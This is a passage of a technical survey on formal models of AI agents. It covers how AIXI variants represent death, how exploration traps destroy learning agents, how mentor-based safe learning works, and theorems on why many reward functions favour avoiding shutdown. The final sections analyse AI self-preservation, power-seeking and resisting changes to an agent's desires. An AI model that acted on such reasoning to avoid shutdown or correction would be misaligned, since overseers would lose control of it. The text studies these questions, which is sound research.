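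The same formula can make joint AIXI overlook its own death. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent receives 1 per step as long as it lives, so leaving the anvil alone is worth 10. It considers two hypotheses about dropping the anvil equally likely. In one, the anvil is harmless. In the other, the agent receives one more reward of 1, and then the sequence stops where its next action should be. The true value of dropping the anvil is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. But joint AIXI predicts each later percept on the condition that it has taken another action. The second hypothesis rules that out, so the calculation excludes it, and dropping the anvil appears to be worth 10. If the sequence instead stopped where a percept should be, the missing probability would count as usual.

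Wyeth and Hutter's own results are about learning. In their simplest environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is a copy of that choice. Ordinary AIXI includes this environment among its hypotheses, so it always gives the correct sequence of percepts at least a fixed share of probability. If the environment takes 10 bits to describe, that share is about one in a thousand. AIXI could then give the correct percept a probability of 0.9 or less on at most 65 steps, because 0.9^66 is less than one in a thousand.

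Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Its hypotheses must also predict the actions, so "the reward copies the action" is only part of a hypothesis. A person would understand this environment almost at once. But Wyeth and Hutter adapt Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result about repeated bits to prove that, for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero.

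Normalising the mixture solves this problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. Whether a similar result holds for environments with chance events is an open question. Because normalising leaves no missing probability, the agent could represent death only as a death percept or an endless run of blank percepts.

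The failure to learn requires someone to choose the actions adversarially. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have few guarantees about what it will do. Joint AIXI may never produce the harmful sequence. If it settled on always choosing 1 in the copying environment, the whole sequence would be computable and its predictions would converge. Nobody has shown that it does so, and its behavior in ordinary environments remains unknown.

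### Agents with accurate models of themselves

AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all easier to compute than AIXI is. Self-prediction also creates a logical problem, since a program could predict its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this problem. It answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

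Reflective AIXI gives its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which makes them as hard to compute as the agent. They can therefore include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can produce estimates that converge to an agent of this type. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but warn that it still assumes unlimited computation and that it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement. The oracle also has to answer questions about programs that never halt. Its answers fill in the missing probability, so reflective AIXI can't use missing probability to represent death either.

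In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues propose Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions. It has a mixture of environments ξ and a mixture of policies ζ, and it updates ζ on its own past actions. At each step, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that ζ will choose all later actions.

Self-AIXI could in principle learn that damage changes its behaviour. Suppose it normally earns 1 per step, but acts at random and earns 0.5 per step whenever its processor overheats. Even if the history records the random actions, AIXI still expects to earn 1 per step with an overheated processor, because it assumes it will choose well. Self-AIXI expects 0.5, because it has learned from the history that it will act at random. However, it has to overheat and recover to learn this, and it couldn't recover from being crushed by an anvil. Catt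 and colleagues' theorems don't cover the case, because they assume the agent always performs the action it selects.

Self-AIXI also keeps its mixture over environments separate from its mixture over policies. If it sees anvils crush processors in an experiment, it updates its beliefs about the environment, but only its own actions change the weights of its policies. Meulemans and colleagues therefore class it as a decoupled agent. Their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, uses a single set of hypotheses, called universes, that each produce both the agent's actions and its percepts. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe can be among them. Because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, the agent starts out expecting similar agents to behave alike.

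| Agent | How it predicts its own later actions | Is its own action evidence about the world? | Can it include itself among its hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Assumes they will be the best available | No | No |
| Joint AIXI | Its hypotheses predict them, but it plans as if they will be the best available | Yes | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Can work them out with the oracle | No | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Learns them from its past actions | No | Yes, with a suitable class of policies |
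| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Learns them together with its percepts | Yes | Yes |

The difference matters when an agent watches an anvil crush its twin. In Bensinger's dialogue, Rob says that people learn about their own mortality by seeing others die, and that AIXI can't do this because it doesn't regard itself as one of them. An agent that expects similar machines to behave alike has a reason to apply its twin's fate to itself, and might predict that its own actions would also stop. Meulemans and colleagues' main results don't establish this, since they are about prediction and cooperation.

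None of the main results about joint AIXI, reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI or Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence establishes whether the agent would avoid death. An agent with an accurate self-model can predict that an anvil will leave it unable to act, but as in the earlier models, whether it avoids the anvil depends on how the value of that outcome compares with the value of living on.

Proofs that these agents eventually act well don't settle the matter either. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, note that the original proof for Self-AIXI made unjustified assumptions. They replace those assumptions by having the agent act at random with a small probability τ at every step, and prove that it eventually comes close to the best possible value. They prove the same for their own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future reward without a model of the environment. When the discount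 factor γ is 0.9 and the permitted shortfall is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their AIQI theorem allows τ up to 0.001. At that rate, if one of ten actions is fatal, random choices alone give AIQI about an even chance of dying within 7,000 steps. A dead agent still counts as optimal under the theorem, because every policy has the same value in an absorbing death state.

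## Exploration that ends in destruction or incapacitation

Exploration can kill learning agents besides AIQI. To find out which actions are good, an agent has to try some that may be bad, and most proofs that it will learn to act well assume it can recover from whatever it tries.

### Traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two small environments in which this assumption fails. In the first, action a always gives a reward of 1, while action b moves the agent to a trap, a state it can never leave and where every reward is 0. In the second, a and b swap effects. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to risk entering the trap with its first action.

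Learning theorists measure such losses as regret. An agent's regret after T steps is the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the total the agent collected. A good learning algorithm has sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. No algorithm achieves this in both of Kosoy's environments. If the agent picks its first action by tossing a coin, there is a 50% chance that it picks the wrong one and loses 1 at every later step, so its expected regret is about T/2.

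Most theorists make assumptions that avoid the problem. Many assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other. Others reset the agent after each episode, or compare it only with what a perfect agent could do from the position its mistakes have left it in. Each approach lets an algorithm try every action, because later gains can make up for early losses or early losses don't count. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed this way for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

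A milder assumption is enough for some purposes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes recoverability, meaning that an agent can follow the worst possible policy for any length of time, then switch to the best one and still get most of the value it would have had by acting well from the start. Recovery only has to be possible if the agent acts well from then on, whereas the stricter version of ergodicity requires the agent to recover no matter how it acts.

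Leike observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that, without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose the agent can earn either 0.5 per step forever, or 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first option is worth 5 and the second about 6.5, so the agent chooses the second even though it knows the rewards will stop. After 1,000 steps it has collected 10, compared with the 500 it would have collected from the first option.

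### How an agent in a trap can count as optimal

An agent that might be in any computable environment can't be sure of sublinear regret, because some of those environments contain traps. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposed two weaker standards. Both compare V*(h), the value of the best policy for the true environment after history h, with V(h), the value of the agent's own policy. Values are scaled between 0 and 1.

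- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero as the history grows, in every environment in the class.
- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero, again in every environment in the class.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, another does so with probability 1/3, and γ is 0.9. An agent takes the better action except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. At each of those steps, however late, its value is about 0.033 below the best possible, so it fails the strong standard. But it takes the worse action at only 100 of the first 10,000 steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero, so it meets the weak standard here.

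Both standards start the comparison from wherever the agent is now. In Kosoy's first environment, every policy is worth 0 once the agent has chosen b at the first step, so the agent counts as optimal from then on, as a dead AIQI does. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments that aren't ergodic.

The standards are still hard to meet. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the policy's choice, and 0 otherwise. The policy always earns 0 there, so Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. They also prove that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly optimal. AIXI fails even the weak standard because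 it can stop exploring.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard by exploring at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores ever more rarely, yet infinitely often, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound. Inq instead sets its probability of exploring by how much it expects to learn. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability goes to zero.

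### Why such an agent tries everything

Cohen and the same two colleagues then asked what happens to an agent that explores this thoroughly in a dangerous world. Their main condition, the No Heaven assumption, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. For example, with γ at 0.9, an agent that gets a reward of 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth never has a value above about 0.94, so this environment satisfies the assumption.

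From this they prove a "try everything" lemma, which applies to any situation that a program could recognise from the agent's history and any plan that a program could carry out. If the situation occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, infinitely often, follow the plan from that situation for any fixed number of steps.

To see why, suppose that a robot passes a red button infinitely often, presses it four times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves like the true one until the fifth press, then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, so the robot must do well in it too to be strongly asymptotically optimal. The robot never presses the button a fifth time, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, the best policy has value 1 each time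 the robot passes the button, while the No Heaven assumption implies that the robot's policy has a value below 1 by some fixed margin. The shortfall doesn't converge to zero, so the robot isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

The argument extends to longer plans. If the robot begins a plan infinitely often but completes it only finitely many times, it is infinitely often one action away from completing it, and the argument applies to that last action.

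The agent may consider the second environment extremely improbable, but asymptotic optimality requires it to succeed in every computable environment. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make flight possible. The idea seemed unlikely, but only jumping could settle it, and never flying might have been a huge loss. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions.

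### The theorem

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps occurring in which following a computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that plan infinitely often. If ε is 0.01, the chance that the event hasn't happened is at most 37 per cent after 100 separate attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

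The agent's destruction is one such event. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is therefore either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result about situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. This result does not cover a danger that appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because its share of the agent's time shrinks to zero.

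They also report that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false. The assumption makes an exception for a possible agent that recognises its designers have decided to give it near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent could stop exploring, but its designers would in effect have frozen its policy.

The proof is not specific to destruction and would apply equally to the agent winning a lottery or painting a wall blue. This is one reason the paper leaves destruction undefined, but there are others. If destruction meant that rewards are zero forever, it might become inaccessible for some obscure reason unrelated to the agent's abilities. That definition could also include too much. An agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine after the original stops receiving rewards, and on some views of personal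 identity it would have survived. For readers who doubt that a precise definition exists, the paper suggests one based on the reader's own judgement. It treats the reader's brain as a probability distribution over answers, and counts the agent as destroyed if the reader, shown its history, would say so with probability above 0.9.

Cohen and colleagues intend "incapacitated" to mean a severe loss of abilities, since even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction, but their formal definition also covers milder cases. Suppose that at step t the most dangerous action available has a 1/t chance of destroying the agent. That chance eventually falls below any fixed ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible, although the agent keeps all its other abilities. The agent can even still make its eventual destruction certain by taking that action at every step, because its chance of surviving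 T such steps is about 1/T.

The theorem also gives no time by which the agent must be destroyed or incapacitated. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and when it explores, it picks one of ten actions at random, one of which is fatal. It has about an even chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a one-in-ten chance of surviving 10 billion. It is certain to die eventually, but a machine with a working life of a few thousand steps might well finish its job first. The result is strongest as an argument against designing agents to be asymptotically optimal.

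### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, tries something new only if it expects to gain more reward than it gives up by trying. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from zero. It therefore assigns probability ¼ to action 1 giving a reward from the start.

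If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and goes back to action 0 if that fails, its value is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so one early attempt is worthwhile. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt at any later time is then worth at most

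102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

where 0.45 is the value of losing one step's reward and then returning to action 0. Since 0.455 is less than 0.5, the agent never tries action 1 again. The same calculation shows that a failure at step 9 would already have been enough.

If action 1 starts to yield reward at step 150, the agent never discovers this and misses half of the available reward for the rest of its life. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Ring and Orseau's survival agent can stop exploring for a similar reason. Like AIXI at the cliff, either agent will take a fatal action if its initial beliefs make that action look promising enough, so weighing risks against benefits doesn't by itself make it safe.

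### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Parents try to arrange things so that a small child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown risks to avoid. Cohen and colleagues compare an exploring agent to such a child and propose Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. When Mentee isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, as AIXI does. To explore, it lets a mentor choose the action, and it learns both how the environment responds and how the mentor tends to act.

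Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if it handed over control for one step, two steps, and so on. Each length adds to the probability of deferring, and adds less when the expected information is smaller. One step can add at most ½, two steps at most 1/6 and three at most 1/12, and these limits sum to 1 over all lengths.

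If Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and its horizon doesn't keep growing, then with probability 1 its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and so does any shortfall in its policy's value relative to the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but it has to be safe, because otherwise there would be no point in letting the mentor explore.

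In the experiment, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells, at least five moves from the start, contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. With γ at 0.99, a trap was worth −3,000 and a dispenser at most 75. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor while deferring to it at about 7 per cent of steps. Mentee also collected more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Because the mentor was told where all the traps were, the experiment shows that Mentee can make good use of a safe mentor, but not how safe a human mentor would be in an unfamiliar place.

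Mentee's guarantee also doesn't rule out destruction. Cohen and colleagues concede that the agent might generalise badly and destroy itself during a non-exploratory step. The theorem would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same position. If Mentee is in a trap, so is the mentor, and the two do equally badly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to guarantees of this kind because they don't count the agent's earlier errors.

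### Guarantees that count the trap

Kosoy proved a result that compares the agent's performance with the best policy's from the first step, so the full loss from entering a trap counts against the agent. At each step, the agent either acts or lets an advisor choose the action. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it has a probability above some ε > 0 of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Suppose there are two possible environments, one where action a is fatal and one where action b is. A single delegation is enough to tell them apart, because if the advisor takes a, the agent learns that b is the fatal action.

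In the general algorithm, the agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses, each describing both an environment and an advisor. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still under consideration implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If so, it delegates to the advisor.

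Kosoy's bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^¼, while the typical number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^¼. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent's horizon 10,000 times longer, yet the bound on the loss falls to a tenth and the agent needs only about ten times as many delegations. The agent can also end up performing much better than its advisor, which might choose an optimal action only one time in a hundred. But the bound on the loss grows at least as fast as N^1.5, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes it at least 1,000 times larger. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, and a real robot may never be in exactly the same state twice.

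To handle new situations, an agent needs some way to apply a mentor's advice about one situation to another. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume "local generalization": a mentor's action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible difference in safety grows in proportion to the distance between the two situations. They treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, and multiply the payoffs to get the probability of avoiding it altogether. Under this measure, a low average risk isn't enough, because a one-in-a-million risk at every step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million steps.

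They first prove that local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose that situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that in each section one of two actions is safe while the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies from section to section without a pattern. An agent that may ask for help only 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it. In general, an agent that asks for help at a vanishing rate is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

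The positive result therefore needs a second assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an agent to learn in a world without catastrophes. The agent then takes the action recommended by its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks for help whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. Learning the policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks for help.

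Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also collect high reward under these conditions, with no resets. In their 2025 paper, they show that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids loses reward at every later step. The agent can lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and by ending up in worse states. Plaut and colleagues show that the combined loss over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on the agent's total extra risk. Since that risk goes to zero, the loss grows more slowly than T.

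The bounds on lost reward and on requests for help both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constant factors, the bound on requests in a million-step run is about 32,000 when n is 1 and more than 500,000 when n is 10. The algorithm must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

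| Method | Environments covered | Required of the mentor | Performance guaranteed | Does falling into a trap count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Any computable environment | Trusted to explore safely | Eventually at least the mentor's | No |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many candidates, each with finitely many states | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Close to the best possible | Yes |
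| Asking about unfamiliar states | Infinitely many states, with similar ones alike | A policy from a known, learnable class | Close to the mentor's | Yes |

In the last of these methods, the mentor sets the standard for safety as well as reward. If the mentor would eventually drive off a cliff, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing the same.

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to reach. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025; published at a conference in 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent sees an input and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

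An agent in this model has to be cautious. Suppose inputs appear at distance 2 with probability ½, at distance 4 with probability ¼, at distance 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, an agent that commits to its first input without looking at it has an infinite expected loss. Caution isn't enough if every input is very far from the familiar one, because the agent then can't find out whether committing is good without risking a ruinous loss. No algorithm achieves sublinear regret in that case.

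Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a distance of about ln T of the familiar input, where T is the planned number of steps. For a million steps, this distance is about 14, so if L is 1, the worst expected loss from one attempt is also about 14. The algorithm divides this region into small cubes and stops committing in a cube once even an optimistic estimate from the results there is negative. Its expected regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of independent inputs. The agent learns from bad but tolerable mistakes, which the models with mentors don't allow for.

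The guarantee depends on abstaining being safe, as it is for a diagnostic program that can decline to give an opinion but not for a drone in mid-air. Liaw and Plaut also note that the model has no permanent traps. The agent can always continue after a loss, and a loss of 1,000, which would ruin a run of 1,000 steps, lowers the average reward over a million steps by only 0.001.

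## Why many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

Shutdown, unlike an accident during exploration, is someone else's decision, and an agent that can predict the decision may have a reason to prevent it. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal supplies such a reason. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels will deliver fewer if its owners switch it off, so it has a reason to keep running even though survival is not part of its goal, and the same is true of a program that proves theorems. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro similarly argued that most agents have a reason to acquire resources, because most goals require matter and computing power and having more usually leads to better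 outcomes.

The argument shows that staying on would be useful, but whether an agent would try to stay on also depends on what it would have to give up and how likely the attempt is to work. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's own aims, but that trying to make the money would take time better spent on other things. The phrase "most goals" is also vague, because there are infinitely many possible goals and no obvious way to count them.

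### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions in a finite Markov decision process are optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown is an absorbing state with its own reward, which the agent keeps receiving forever. Their main results concern an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, which depends only on where the agent ends up. A discounting agent does the same in the limit where γ approaches 1.

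Suppose a robot can end up in four absorbing states: shutdown, or staying permanently in the kitchen, workshop or garden. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/4 for a robot that barely discounts future rewards. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the probability is 1/100.

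Patience matters because the robot may have to pass through other states before it reaches the rooms. Suppose shutdown is one step away and the three rooms lie beyond a corridor, whose reward is drawn from the same distribution as the other rewards. A robot with γ close to 0 compares only shutdown with the corridor, so it finds shutdown best with probability 1/2.

The theorem doesn't need a probability distribution. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 to the four states, and six of them give the 10 to shutdown. In each of those six, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. A second swap restores the original assignment, so two different assignments never become the same one after the first swap. So at least as many assignments favour avoiding shutdown as favour it.

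Turner and colleagues call the full set of 24 reward functions an orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour an outcome if, in every orbit, at least as many favour it as favour the alternative, whatever the reward values are. The general theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours the outcome, counting ties, although in this example the share is three quarters.

In Pac-Man, a player who moves into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

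The same argument shows that the robot is as likely to avoid the kitchen as to avoid shutdown, and it prefers shutdown to the kitchen half the time. It usually avoids shutdown only because the modeller counts shutdown as one outcome and the rooms as three, so the result depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the robot can choose where it shuts down, and the model has a separate shutdown state for each of six places, there are six shutdown states and three rooms, and one of the shutdown states is best with probability 2/3.

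Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best reward the agent can get from there. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and a second action leads to one with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because seeking power there is usually a detour.

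### What the shutdown state is worth

The probability of 1/4 depends on drawing the reward for shutdown from the same distribution as the other rewards. If designers instead follow the convention of giving a stopped agent zero reward, the probability is very different.

| Reward for shutdown | Rewards for the three rooms | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| From the same distribution as the rooms | Any continuous distribution | 1/4 |
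| 0 | All positive | 0 |
| 0 | All negative | 1 |
| 0 | Independent, equally likely to be positive or negative | 1/8 |
| 0.9 | Independent, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.73 |

The permutation argument fails here because it would swap the kitchen's reward with shutdown's, and the convention fixes shutdown's reward at zero. As in the earlier models of death, an optimal agent avoids shutdown if the rooms' rewards are all positive and chooses it if they are all negative. The number of rooms makes no difference in either case.

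### Agents that don't optimise

Real agents rarely find the optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument doesn't depend on finding it. They simplify Pac-Man to three final outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple), with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit has the highest utility in four of the six possible orders, and death has it in the other two.

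The general condition is called retargetability. Suppose that for every setting of an agent's parameters that leads to death, n permuted settings lead to survival. If the model allows all these permuted settings and no two of them coincide, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit (the set of all permutations of a given setting) lead to survival as to death. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets the condition. So does an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, since it also survives under four of the six possible orderings of the outcomes by utility. An agent that heads for the ghost whatever its parameters are does not. An agent can therefore tend to survive just because more outcomes involve survival than death, even if it isn't competent at pursuing goals.

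Whether most reward functions favour survival also depends on what the rewards are attached to. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If each move has its own reward and the agent picks the highest, most reward functions lead to death, because four of the five moves are fatal. If the rewards are attached to the screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps, most reward functions lead it down the ladder, because far more screens are possible if it survives.

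Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the rewards can't lead it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores several rooms can learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword farther away, depending on which is worth more. By the same reasoning, present-day agents may fail to resist shutdown only because they can't learn how. The theorem doesn't establish that future systems will be retargetable in the relevant way.

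### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the theorem to agents whose goals come from training. It assumes that an agent learns a goal, which it represents as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

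Suppose the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on training, so swapping rewards among them produces another goal consistent with the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of these goals, where n is the number of states that it can reach and keep revisiting often enough. That is at least 3/4 of the goals with three such states, and at least 99 per cent with 99.

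"Often enough" means the expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is greater than one. A state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

In this model the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent receives it forever. Suppose that each of the four states in the earlier example is one step away, γ is 0.9, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Staying in a room is then worth ten times that room's reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every room. The probability that shutdown is best falls from 1/4 to 1/4,000.

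Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards were instead drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, shutdown would be best with probability 0.86, because it would replace an endless series of penalties with a single one.

### From counting to prediction

The proportion of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown can be read as a probability only if every permutation of a reward function is equally likely to be chosen. Turner and colleagues count permutations equally, but acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some permutations more likely than others. A designer who chooses one of the 24 assignments of 10, 5, 3 and 0 has reasons for the choice, so 6/24 is not the chance that shutdown gets the 10. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but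 the theorem counts reward functions and doesn't measure how hard they are to specify.

For trained agents, the same doubt applies to the assumption that training selects uniformly from the goal set. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the simplifications they would like future work to examine, and their own CoinRun example is evidence against it. A uniform choice would give unrelated rewards to unfamiliar states, so an agent in a new level would probably head for an arbitrary spot. The real agent ran to the end of the level, which suggests that training favours goals that extend a familiar pattern. Such a pattern could favour either shutdown or avoiding it, depending on the training. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent experienced the shutdown state during training, because its goal must then be consistent with what happened there.

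Gallow accepts the random selection but doubts that much follows from it. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, just as the robot is equally likely to prefer shutdown or the kitchen. When Sia has more options or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards actions that allow more choices later, and, in many simple decisions, towards keeping the same desires.

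Suppose that Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires and get the first prize. Sia may also care whether its desires change, so there are three possible outcomes. If the values Sia assigns to these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them. Gallow accepts that such an agent may resist a shutdown whose purpose is to change its desires.

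A bias towards having more choices can still lead an agent to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with playing, so random desires are much more likely to favour playing than safety. If Sia plans to play ten rounds, its chance of surviving is only 16 per cent. The shutdown theorems are consistent with this example because they compare certain shutdown with everything else the agent could do. They don't show that an agent would avoid a risk of shutdown that comes with additional options.

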